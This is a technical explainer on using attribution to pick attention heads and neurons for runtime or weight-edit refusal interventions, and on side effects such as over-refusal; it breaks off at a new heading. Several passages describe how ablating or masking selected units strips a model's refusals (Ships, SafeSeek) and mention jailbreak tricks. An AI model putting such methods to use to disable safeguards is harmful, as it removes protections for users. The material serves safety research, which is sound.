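# Runtime safety interventions on attention heads and feed-forward neurons found by attribution, and their effects on harmless outputs

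## What is changed inside the model, and what counts as a side effect?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, which stay fixed after training, and its activations, the intermediate values it computes for each token it reads or writes. Developers usually make a model safer by training it further, which adjusts weights throughout the network. A narrower approach changes the output of only the few internal parts that seem responsible for one behaviour, such as refusing to help with a crime. This is called a runtime intervention if it changes activations while the model runs, or a weight edit if an equivalent change is stored in the weights.

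The interventions act on attention heads and feed-forward neurons, both called "units" here. Researchers choose units by attribution, which scores each one by its estimated contribution to some output. The interventions target harmful requests, but the same units also help process harmless ones. Any damage to the model's answers to harmless requests is a side effect.

The questions "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?" can serve as an example throughout. The second is about stopping a running program. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a test suite built from contrasts like this one. A well-calibrated model refuses the first question and answers the second, but they share most of their words, so a crude change that makes the model more likely to refuse when "kill" appears may affect both.

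### How heads and neurons add to the residual stream

At every token position the model carries a long vector, the residual stream. The network is a stack of layers, each made of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, and each block reads the stream and adds something to it. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, write these additions out unit by unit. In slightly simplified notation, and without the normalisation step before each block, one layer turns the stream x into x″ like this:

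x′ = x + h₁W₁ + h₂W₂ + … (one term per attention head)

x″ = x′ + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … (one term per feed-forward neuron)

A head combines information from the current and earlier positions into a weighted mix, a short vector h whose entries are the head's channels. The head's output matrix W converts h into a vector the same length as the stream. Heads are the only units that move information between positions. For example, a head at the word "process" can bring in the fact that "Python" came just before it.

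A neuron computes a single number *a*, its activation, from the stream at one position only, and adds a fixed vector *v*, multiplied by *a*, to the stream at that position. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of such methods, describes a neuron as a pair of weights: a "key" that determines how strongly the neuron responds and a "value", *v*, that it writes to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token, including tokens that would begin a refusal or an answer.

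Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can remove or rescale one term without changing the others in that sum. But later layers read the altered stream, so their heads and neurons produce different outputs too. The total effect of changing one unit in an early layer therefore rarely equals that unit's own contribution.

### Four operations

| Operation | A head's output h becomes | A neuron's activation a becomes |
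|---|---|---|
| Ablation | zero, or its average over a set of texts | zero, or its average over a set of texts |
| Patching | the h from another run | the a from another run |
| Scaling | αh, or h ⊙ s with a separate factor for each channel | αa |
| Steering | h plus a chosen vector | a plus a chosen number |

The sign ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A factor below 1 damps a unit and a factor above 1 strengthens it.

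Ablation can set a unit's output to zero or to its average, and the choice matters. If the unit seldom outputs zero in normal use, zeroing it gives later layers an input unlike those they received in training. Some of the resulting damage may then come from the unfamiliar input rather than from the loss of the unit. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) discuss this confound at length in *Faithfulness to Refusal*. Replacing the output with its average is usually milder.

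Patching mainly tests cause and effect. A researcher runs the question about killing a person, saves one head's output, and inserts it into a run on the Python question. If the model is now more likely to refuse, that output carried something that matters for refusing. The two prompts must line up token by token, so Chu and colleagues use pairs of equal length that differ in a single word, such as instructions for making a "bomb" and a "model". A deployed model has no matching second run for each user's request, though a saved value can stand in for one. Zhang and colleagues point out that ablation and patching are the same operations whether the aim is to diagnose a unit or to control the model.

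Steering usually acts on the whole residual stream rather than a single unit. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, use the standard form, which replaces the stream x with x + αnv, where v is a direction of length one, α sets the strength and n adjusts for the typical size of activations in that layer. They compute v from the difference between the average activations on prompts that express a behaviour and on prompts that suppress it. A related operation replaces x with x − (x·v)v, which removes the stream's component along v.

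All four operations can act at any token position, and studies differ in which positions they pick. *ASGUARD* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) scales a head's channels at every position. Ong and colleagues likewise steer at every token of the prompt and the answer. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) compares five steering methods, four of which act on all tokens and one only on tokens after the user's instruction. These models process text from left to right, so a change at one position can affect only that position and later ones. Steering that starts after the Python question therefore doesn't change how the model processes the question itself.

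### When a runtime change equals a weight edit

Suppose the intervention multiplies a head's channels by the same factors s at every token. Park and colleagues show that the factors can move into the output matrix:

(h ⊙ s)W = h(diag(s)W)

Here diag(s) is a matrix with the factors on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Take a head with two channels, h = (4, 1), and output matrix rows w₁ and w₂. Halving the first channel at runtime gives 2w₁ + w₂. Halving the stored row w₁ instead gives 4(½w₁) + w₂, which is the same vector. The equivalence also holds for a neuron, since (αa)v = a(αv). Chu and colleagues use this equivalence. They first multiply the contributions of selected heads by 2 and of selected neurons by 1.5 at runtime, and later store such factors in the weights as a permanent edit.

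Zero ablation sets every factor to zero. Replacing a unit with its average at every token can also be done as a weight edit, by deleting the unit's output weights and adding its average contribution back as a constant, or bias. A fixed steering vector applied at every token can also be written as a bias. If the architecture has no bias at the right place, the edit has to add one.

Eswar and colleagues ablate by editing the weights directly. They write each linear step of the network as y = Wx + b, where row i of W and entry i of b produce output number i. Setting both to zero holds that output at zero for every token of every prompt. They call what they remove a neuron row, but a row is not always a unit in the sense used here. A row of the matrix that feeds the neurons corresponds to one neuron. A row of a query, key or value matrix (the matrices from which a head computes what to attend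 to and what to copy) gives only one channel inside a head. A row of a block's final output matrix gives one coordinate of what the block adds to the stream, to which all of its heads or neurons contribute. Evidence about rows therefore applies only partly to heads and neurons.

Other interventions have no equivalent fixed weight edit. A stored weight applies at every position, including the developer's hidden instructions at the start of the conversation, so it cannot reproduce scaling that begins with the first word of the answer. It also cannot reproduce a change that depends on the prompt. A rule that strengthens refusal for "kill a person" and does nothing for "kill a Python process" needs two values of s, and diag(s)W can hold only one. Conditional interventions like this need extra computation while the model runs.

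When a runtime change is exactly equivalent to a weight edit, both produce the same outputs up to rounding. They therefore have the same side effects, and a study of one is evidence about the other. An operator can switch off the runtime change for a given request, while the edited model is an ordinary model file that needs no special code.

### Four kinds of side effect

Ong and colleagues define a side effect broadly, as any effect of steering on a behaviour other than the one steered. A safety intervention that also shortens answers therefore has a side effect, even if no one objects to shorter answers. Four narrower kinds of side effect cover most of what a user or developer would consider damage.

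The most obvious side effect is over-refusal, as when the model declines to explain how to stop a Python process. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) uses several developers' definition of over-refusal, which is refusing even though a safe and plausible answer is possible.

A model that has lost capability still answers, but it may give a command that does not exist or get a calculation wrong that it got right before the intervention.

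The text itself can also get worse, with repetition, broken grammar or sentences that do not follow from one another. Ong and colleagues note that excessive steering often leads to such degenerate output, and they keep each intervention weak enough to avoid it.

Finally, an intervention against one risk can increase another. A model that now refuses more requests for help with crimes might also flatter its users more, make up more facts or rely more on stereotypes. Siu and colleagues call such interactions between safety behaviours entanglement. They measure it as the root mean square of the changes in score on all datasets outside the target behaviour. Squaring removes the sign, so an improvement raises the value as much as an equal decline. The individual scores are therefore needed to tell whether a high value reflects harm.

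### What the common measures can detect

Attack success rate is the share of adversarial harmful requests that the model answers harmfully. The attacker may have put the request into the past tense, for example, or added a string of characters that an optimisation program found to defeat refusals, and the rate for one attack may not hold for another. A second model usually judges the answers. Some papers report the reverse, such as the "safety rate" of Chu and colleagues, which is the share of harmful requests whose responses are labelled safe by Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta. Both figures measure whether the intervention achieves its purpose, but almost nothing about its side effects. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, and one that produced only gibberish would probably do very well. Running the same classifier on harmless prompts does not help much, as *Beyond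 Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains, because a refusal to discuss Python processes contains nothing unsafe, so the classifier labels it safe and misses the over-refusal.

XSTest measures over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech and violence inside video games. It also has 200 contrasting unsafe prompts to detect models that comply with everything. Röttger and colleagues labelled the responses by hand as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. Any direct attempt to answer counts as compliance, so a model passes even if it gives the wrong command for stopping a Python process. Automated scoring can mislabel responses. A search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" classed a reply about a dead hamster as a refusal because it opened with condolences.

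The prompts are also short, single English questions, which many newer models handle easily. *ORFuzz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on a sample of the safe prompts, and three of the models refused none of them. An intervention could therefore make a model slightly more cautious without changing how it responds to such questions. Röttger and colleagues caution more generally that the test can reveal a model's weaknesses but cannot establish its strengths.

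OR-Bench-Hard was designed to be harder. Cui and colleagues had a language model write harmful requests in ten categories and rewrite each as five harmless-looking ones. Three other models then voted on which rewrites were actually safe, which left 80,000 prompts. The Hard subset keeps about 1,000 that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. The refusal rate on this subset is useful for comparing a model before and after an intervention, but it does not show how often ordinary users would meet a refusal. It is also not comparable with rates from studies that sample the full 80,000 prompts.

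Researchers disagree about whether the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard are harmless. Cui and colleagues calculated that under 2% of the prompts that pass their filter would be toxic. In the ORFuzz study, 20 volunteers judged a tenth of the Hard subset, and the majority considered about half of those prompts harmful. One was a question about expressing controversial opinions online "while avoiding detection". The volunteers agreed with one another only moderately, so their judgment isn't conclusive either. The Hard subset keeps only prompts that several models refused, which tends to raise the proportion of harmful ones, so the two figures are less contradictory than they look. Some of the extra refusals measured on OR-Bench-Hard after an intervention may be ones that many people would want.

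Studies often measure capability with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems that take several steps to solve. A fall in either score is good evidence of lost capability, but a steady score is weaker evidence that nothing was lost. A model can pick the right letter on MMLU without being able to write a coherent paragraph, and neither test is designed around requests that look dangerous, so over-refusal can grow while both scores stay level. The two tests also may not be fully independent. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models and found that knowledge tests and reasoning tests rank them in much the same order, whereas over-refusal tests measure something distinct. However, that study compared different models, and an edit to a few units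 within one model could still damage arithmetic and spare factual recall.

Perplexity is the usual check on fluency. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token after reading those before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. The text is commonly WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A sharp rise shows that the intervention has disturbed the model's general grasp of language. But the model is predicting someone else's prose here and not writing its own, so perplexity can miss an answer that starts well and then drifts into repetition. It also involves no requests at all, which means that a model could refuse every question about Python processes and still predict an encyclopaedia as well as before.

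## How does attribution choose heads and neurons?

Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in many of these studies, has 1,024 attention heads and about 459,000 feed-forward neurons. Changing a few of these units requires a rule for choosing them, called a selector. A selector scores every unit and picks from one end of the ranking. Selectors differ mainly in how they compute the score, and most share the other steps.

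### From paired prompts to a ranked list

Researchers start with pairs of prompts that are alike except that one is harmful and the other is harmless. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 pairs such as "Instructions to plant a bomb" and "Instructions to plant a flower". Comparing the two prompts cancels much of what they share. With the harmful prompt alone, heads and neurons that parse English or recognise a request for instructions would also score highly.

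The next ingredient is a target quantity, a single number that is high when the model is about to refuse. Eswar and colleagues build one from logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. They list up to 40 typical openings of refusals ("Unfortunately", "I must decline") and up to 40 of compliant answers ("Sure", "Absolutely"), and take the first token of each. Their algorithm then computes

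m = (average logit of the refusal tokens) − (average logit of the compliance tokens)

at the last position of the prompt. The subtraction matters because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A unit that does only that raises the refusal logits but has no effect on m.

This target covers only the first token of the answer, and a model can begin with "Unfortunately" and then help anyway. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues avoid this problem by using whole responses. Their target is the log-probability of the response to the harmful prompt, normally a refusal, minus the log-probability of the response to the harmless prompt. *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of difference but scores prompt tokens rather than units inside the model. It then steers the whole residual stream, so attribution guides the intervention without choosing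 heads or neurons.

Eswar and colleagues want the model to refuse more, so they look for weight rows that push m down, towards compliance. They average each row's downward push separately over the harmful and harmless prompts, convert both averages to percentile ranks within the layer, and subtract the harmless rank from the harmful one. They then subtract a penalty, λ times the row's percentile rank for predicting ordinary text, which moves rows that are important for fluent language down the list. For example, if a row is at the 95th percentile on harmful prompts, the 40th on harmless ones and the 80th for ordinary text, its final score with λ = 0.5 is 0.95 − 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.15.

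Attribution scores rank components but don't set a cutoff, so two studies used trial interventions to decide how many to change. Eswar and colleagues tested 36 combinations of λ and the share of rows to zero (0.5% to 10%), applying each as a weight edit. Among the combinations where the edited model refused at most 10% of the matched harmless prompts and had a perplexity of at most 100, they chose the one that led to the most refusals of harmful prompts. Low over-refusal on the matched prompts is therefore partly a result of the selection, and other test sets are needed to show whether it holds more widely. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues searched over the percentage of heads to steer and the strength of steering.

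### Activation patching and the indirect effect

Changing "flower" to "bomb" alters the output by many routes at once. The indirect effect of a unit is the part of that change that passes through the unit. Activation patching measures it directly, as the distance the target moves when the unit's output from the bomb prompt goes into the run on the flower prompt. In the notation of Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, slightly simplified, the effect of unit n is

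I(n) = L(x with n set to n(x′)) − L(x)

where L is the target quantity, x the prompt being run and x′ the other prompt of the pair. They average over many pairs and rank units by the size of the result.

Researchers judge methods that use less compute against this one, which takes a separate forward pass (one run of the model from input to output) for each unit and each pair of prompts. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron once per position. There are far fewer heads, so patching them one by one is often feasible. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) organises the patching as a search that starts at the output, finds the connections that matter there, and then examines the units behind them in the same way.

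The direction of patching also affects which units are found. Noising inserts a value from the harmless run into the harmful run and checks whether refusal weakens. Denoising inserts a value from the harmful run into the harmless one and checks whether refusal appears. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) compares them on two small circuits. If either of two units is enough to produce the behaviour, noising one of them has no effect because the other still produces it, while denoising finds both. If the behaviour needs both units, noising finds both and denoising one at a time finds neither. Removing refusal may therefore require a different list of units from installing it. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes running both tests and combining the results.

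### Attribution patching

A gradient says how much the target would change per unit of change in an activation, if the change were tiny. One backward pass, which works from the output back to the input, gives the gradient for every activation in the model. Attribution patching assumes that the same rate holds over the whole distance between the two runs:

I(n) ≈ (n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂L/∂n

with the gradient taken in the run on x. If a neuron's activation is 3.0 on the harmful prompt and 0.5 on the harmless one, and the gradient is 0.2, the estimated effect of patching in the harmless value is −2.5 × 0.2 = −0.5. For a head, the dot stands for multiplying channel by channel and adding up. Two forward passes and one backward pass produce estimates for all units together.

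The estimate is a first-order Taylor expansion, which assumes that effects are linear, so it errs where they are not. Kramár and colleagues found two ways in which it misses important units. The first is saturation, where a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, so a small change hardly shifts the attention but a large one might. They correct for this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the linear estimate only for the steps that follow. The second is cancellation, where a unit pushes the target up directly but also causes later layers to push it down. If the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in either can make the estimate far too small. To correct for this, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and average the absolute values of the results.

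They also recommend testing the top-ranked units with real activation patching. This removes units that the estimate scored too high, but it can't recover those ranked too low, because they are unlikely to be tested.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to curvature in the layers after the unit, rather than at the unit itself. Writing δ for the change in activation, they split the error into

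½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. One extra backward pass per unit gives the first term. Its size relative to the original estimate serves as a warning score: near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate. In one small model, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged ones were that wrong. In GPT-2, a head that activation patching ranked 7th came 27th under attribution patching, and its warning score was 1.32.

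How much these errors matter depends on the task. Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was about 20% on both tracking names and comparing years, but 53% on recalling facts. Their correction, applied in five small steps, cut the error to 4% on tracking names but only to 49% on recalling facts. None of these tasks involves refusal, so the figures can't be carried over to safety work, but they are a reason not to treat attribution scores as measurements of true effects.

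### Integrated gradients

The gradient at a single point can be zero even for a unit that strongly affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, yet changing x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

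Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual value x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the right answer, 1. The scores of all inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over steps replaces the integral and requires one gradient computation per step. Sundararajan and colleagues describe 20 to 300 steps. In their language-model experiments, Eswar and colleagues use 16 steps and Nguyen and colleagues use 5.

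The original method scores inputs. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) extended it to hidden units with conductance, the share of the attribution that flows through a given unit. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) then proved that conductance equals integrated gradients computed at the hidden layer, along the path its activations take as the input changes. This result made conductance easier to compute.

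### A toy case with a backup unit

Suppose two units with activations a and b produce a refusal score R = min(1, a + b). On a harmful prompt a = b = 1, and the baseline for both is 0. Either unit alone is enough for a full refusal.

At the actual point, a + b = 2, which is above the cap of 1, so a small change in a or b does not change R and both gradients are zero. Removing only a leaves R at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, and so does removing only b, but removing both takes R from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients increases both units together from 0 to 1. After a fraction t of the path, their sum is 2t, which reaches the cap at t = ½. Each gradient is 1 before that point and 0 after it, so each unit scores 0.5, and the two scores add up to the whole change in R.

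| How the score is computed | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one unit from the full run | 0 | 0 |
| Add one unit to the baseline run | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution patching at the full run | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution patching at the baseline run | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, both units moving together | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, one unit moving and the other held at 1 | 0 | 0 |

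Attribution patching correctly estimates that removing either unit alone has no effect, so a list built from single removals leaves out both units, although removing them together eliminates the refusal. Zhang and Wang use the version of integrated gradients in the table's last row, one head at a time, as a baseline. It takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more. With enough steps, it reproduces activation patching exactly, so it also misses both units. "Integrated gradients" can therefore refer to two selectors that give different results for the same units.

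Integrated gradients with both units moving does select them, but the score of 0.5 doesn't predict the effect of ablating a alone, which leaves R unchanged. The score is a unit's share of a joint effect, and an intervention produces that effect only if the cutoff keeps both units. Redundancy also dilutes scores. With ten such units instead of two, each would score only 0.1 and might fall below the cutoff, even though the ten together control the refusal completely. The score doesn't predict the effect of strengthening a either, because doubling a does nothing while R is at its cap.

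The method can also miss a unit that matters by itself. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and baseline 0. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is smaller all along the path. But setting x₂ to zero would also make the output zero. If x₁ and x₂ were two units behind a refusal, the selector would rank x₂ last, even though ablating it would work just as well as ablating x₁. So the ranking has to be checked with the same operation and group of units that the final intervention will use.

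### EAP-IG: scoring connections

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, apply the idea to connections between components. In their graph the nodes are attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, and an edge from u to v stands for what v reads of u's output. Edge attribution patching scores every edge with a single gradient. Their version, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages over m points:

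score(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))/∂zᵥ, for k = 1, …, m

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the original and the altered prompt, and the derivative is with respect to v's input. The z and z′ inside L are the two prompts' embeddings, the vectors the model converts tokens into before the first layer. The points between them are blends of the two prompts and correspond to no actual text. The scores may not add up exactly to the total change, because the formula multiplies an average gradient by the difference between the endpoints, regardless of the path the activations took between them.

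Hanna and colleagues found that m = 5 was enough, so the method takes about five times as much computation as a single gradient. In the toy case, five points give gradients of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so each unit would score 0.4 rather than 0.5. They tested the method on GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges, by replacing the activations on all edges outside the selected set and checking whether the model still showed the behaviour. On six simple language tasks, the edges selected by EAP-IG did at least as well as those selected by the single-gradient version, though edges selected by full activation patching sometimes did better than both.

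EAP-IG can also use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, as its target. A single gradient can't, because at the original prompt the model's output doesn't differ from itself, so the divergence and its gradient are both zero. At the blended points they generally aren't. KL divergence suits any task because it registers every change in the output, but this is also a drawback for safety work, since a change of tone counts as much as a change from refusing to answering. To find heads behind a jailbreak, Park and colleagues use 100 steps, keep the top 5,000 edges, and compare successful attacks with failed ones to narrow the result down. The usual form of EAP-IG treats each feed-forward block as a single node, so it can pick out heads but not individual neurons.

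### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards from the output, but it uses redistribution rules instead of the gradient. It divides the target quantity among the inputs of the last layer in proportion to their contributions, then repeats this layer by layer. The rules aim to keep the total constant. The relevance of an activation a is a × ρ, where ρ is a propagation coefficient used in place of the gradient.

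In Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, most of the rules for language models amount to treating some factors as constants during the backward pass. These include the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation step and the gate inside a neuron's activation function. With those held still, the network is close to linear and the signal passes back with less noise. The paper then puts ρ into attribution patching in place of the gradient:

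I(n) ≈ (n(x′) − n(x)) · ρ

The new scores still take two forward passes and one backward pass to compute. On a task in which the model must name the person who receives an object, their correlation with activation patching was 0.956 for the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The gains were smaller for attention outputs than for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream.

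Sundararajan and colleagues object that such rules can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. In the toy case, let s = a + b and write R as s × g, with g = min(1, s)/s. On the harmful prompt g = ½, and holding it constant gives each unit a relevance of 0.5. But R also equals 1 − ReLU(1 − s). In this form the ReLU receives −1 and outputs 0, so treating its gate as a constant passes no relevance back, and both units get zero. Holding attention weights constant causes a more practical problem. If one unit marks the word "person" so that later heads attend to it, the rule gives the unit no credit for changing where those heads attend. Eswar and colleagues use a variant, AttnLRP, with special rules for attention.

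These differences affect which units a study changes. Eswar and colleagues ranked weight rows by their importance to refusal, once with relevance propagation and once with integrated gradients. Only 3–6% of the rows in either method's top 1% were in both, yet zeroing the rows from either list could make the models refuse more. This may be because, as in the toy case, a behaviour with many backups can be changed through several different sets of units.

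### What "influence" means here

Some papers call a unit's score its influence. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) defines the influence of an internal unit in an image classifier as, essentially, the average gradient of a chosen output quantity with respect to that unit, over a chosen distribution of inputs. The score helps explain one output when the distribution is a single input, and picks out units that matter for a whole class, such as all harmful requests, when the distribution covers that class.

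Influence functions relate a model's predictions to its training examples. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) uses them to estimate how a model's predictions would change if one example were removed from its training data, without retraining the model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applies them to language models with at least 810 million parameters. The result is a ranking of training texts, which might explain where a refusal came from but doesn't identify a head or neuron to change.

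### Selectors that use no gradient

The alternative that needs the least compute is to compare activations. A researcher records each unit's average output on harmful and on harmless prompts and ranks units by the difference, which takes only forward passes. But a neuron that responds strongly to the word "bomb" and writes to a direction that later layers don't use would top this list and have no effect on refusal. Attribution patching multiplies the same difference by a gradient to account for how the rest of the model uses it.

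Linear probes have a similar weakness. A probe is a simple classifier trained to tell from one head's output which kind of text the model is processing. High accuracy shows that the head's output contains this information, but not that the model uses it. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues use an established method that probes each head at the final token and ranks heads by the probe's accuracy on held-out examples. On Qwen-14B, steering the heads chosen by patching scores produced more successful refusals than steering those chosen by probes, but on OLMo-13B the heads chosen by probes did better with two of the three steering methods.

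Projection scores a unit by what it writes rather than when it is active. Eswar and colleagues point to earlier work that traced refusal to a single direction in the residual stream, whose removal stops the model from refusing. Given such a direction d, of length one, a neuron with activation a and output vector v contributes a(v·d) along it, and a head contributes (hW)·d. One forward pass gives these numbers for all units, but they measure only each unit's direct contribution along d. A head in an early layer that recognises a dangerous request and passes that information to later heads may write almost nothing along d, even if the model would not refuse without it.

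Ablating heads one at a time does capture such effects. The best-known score of this kind in safety research is the Safety Head ImPortant Score, or Ships, from Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*. For a single harmful request q and a head h it is

Ships(q, h) = KL( p(q; full model) ‖ p(q; model without h) )

where p is the distribution over next tokens. They remove a head by multiplying some of its weights by a tiny number, so these are weight edits. Shrinking the value weights nearly silences the head. Shrinking the query or key weights leaves it active but makes it attend equally to every token so far, so it can no longer pick out the relevant ones. This second form did more damage to safety. In Llama-2-7b-chat, removing the top-scoring head for each request in this way raised the average attack success rate from 0.04 to 0.64.

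Zhou and colleagues define a separate version for whole datasets, which compares internal activations instead of output probabilities. They collect the final-layer activations for all harmful requests in a matrix and use singular value decomposition to extract its main directions, first with the head in place and then without it. The score is the sum of the angles between the two sets of directions. A search algorithm called Sahara uses this score to build a group of heads step by step. In a case like the toy one, removing just one unit changes nothing, so the score would give no basis for starting with either.

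Neither version of Ships shows whether removing a head moves the model towards compliance. KL divergence is never negative, and a head whose removal produced nonsense would score as high as one whose removal produced compliance. Zhou and colleagues argue that refusals are so uniform that any departure from them suggests a move towards answering. That is plausible if the model stays fluent after the edit, but the score doesn't measure fluency. Ships also uses only harmful requests, so it cannot distinguish a head that specifically supports refusal from one that the model needs for all requests.

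### Learning the selection directly

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains the selection directly instead of using a separate score. During the forward pass, the method multiplies each unit's output by a mask value of 1, which leaves the unit unchanged, or 0, which removes it (zero ablation at runtime). Gradient descent can't adjust a value that jumps between 0 and 1, so the method trains a continuous number for each mask and rounds it in the forward pass. The backward pass treats the rounding step as if its slope were 1, a technique called the straight-through estimator.

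For safety, SafeSeek trains two masks at once, using 100 examples. The first defines a nearly complete network that should stop refusing but keep its other abilities. The second defines a small set of units that should still refuse on their own. Penalties discourage overlap between the two and keep the second set small. The same optimisation selects from both heads and neurons, though SafeSeek defines a neuron more broadly than usual, as any single output of a weight matrix.

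In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the first mask removed 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons. The attack success rate rose from 0.8% to 96.9% on requests like those in training, and from 7.9% to 81.5% on a different benchmark. MMLU scores fell by 5.5 points and GSM8K scores by 2.9. A neuron-only mask raised the attack success rate almost as much by removing 0.32% of neurons, while a head-only mask removed 8.89% of heads and reached an attack success rate of only 60.2%.

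The evidence for the second mask is weaker. It kept 0.32% of heads and 1.38% of neurons, and the attack success rate was 0%, which Yu and colleagues take as proof that this small circuit is sufficient for refusal. But a network that has lost more than 98% of its units may not produce readable text, which could also give a rate of 0%. Yu and colleagues attribute a low attack success rate in another experiment to the collapse of the model. The two masks also differ in size, so the units whose removal ends refusal are not the same set as those that are supposedly sufficient for it.

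Training all masks together improves on scoring units one by one because the loss depends on the whole selection and can reward removing a unit along with its backup. The problem in the toy case partly remains, though, because all masks start near 1, where the gradient of R with respect to a and b is zero. The refusal score therefore does not push either mask away from its starting value until something else has lowered one of them.

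## Do the chosen units really control refusal?

A high attribution score predicts that changing a unit will change refusal. Experiments that make the change can support three different claims.

A change is sufficient if it is enough to produce the intended effect, such as a refusal where the model used to answer. It is specific if a similar change to other units of the same kind doesn't produce that effect. Units are necessary for a behaviour if the model can't produce it without them. Suppose a model answers "How can I kill a person?" and silencing twenty neurons makes it refuse. That change is sufficient, and it is also specific if silencing twenty random neurons in the same layers leaves the answer unchanged. But neither result shows that only these neurons would work, since silencing a different twenty might have worked as well.

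An intervention that makes a model refuse more has to be sufficient. It should also be specific, because otherwise the developer could have picked units at random. The units don't have to be necessary, since it doesn't matter to the developer whether another set would also have worked. Necessity matters when the aim is to remove refusals, for instance to reduce over-refusal, because other units may go on producing them. It also matters to anyone who calls a set of units the refusal mechanism or plans to monitor only that set. Eswar and colleagues claim that their edits are sufficient and specific, and say that they did not test necessity.

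### A stable ranking can be wrong

Before turning to refusal, Eswar and colleagues tested whether seven selectors could tell important weight rows from unimportant ones on ordinary text. The selectors were random scores, the average size of a row's weights, a pruning score called Wanda that also counts the size of the row's inputs, average activation, layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients, and a consensus that averages the ranks from the last two. In five models, they zeroed the rows that each selector ranked lowest and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. If a selector is good, zeroing these rows should raise perplexity only slightly.

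They also computed each ranking twice, from 8 texts and from 128, to see how much it changed. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has a perplexity of 10.6 before any edit:

| Selector | Correlation between the two rankings | Perplexity without the lowest-ranked 30% of rows |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
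| Consensus | 0.945 | 66 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 |

At this rate, even the best selector significantly damaged the model, but the two most stable ones destroyed it. Stability shows that a score doesn't depend much on which texts the researcher used, but the score can still be wrong in the same way for every text. For example, ranking the rows by their position in the model file would be perfectly stable but useless. Wanda is somewhat similar because its score depends mostly on the weights, which are the same for every text. Attribution scores vary more because they depend on how the model processes particular texts. A developer who checked only that a selector returned the same units on new prompts could therefore approve a bad selector.

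### Making a model refuse more

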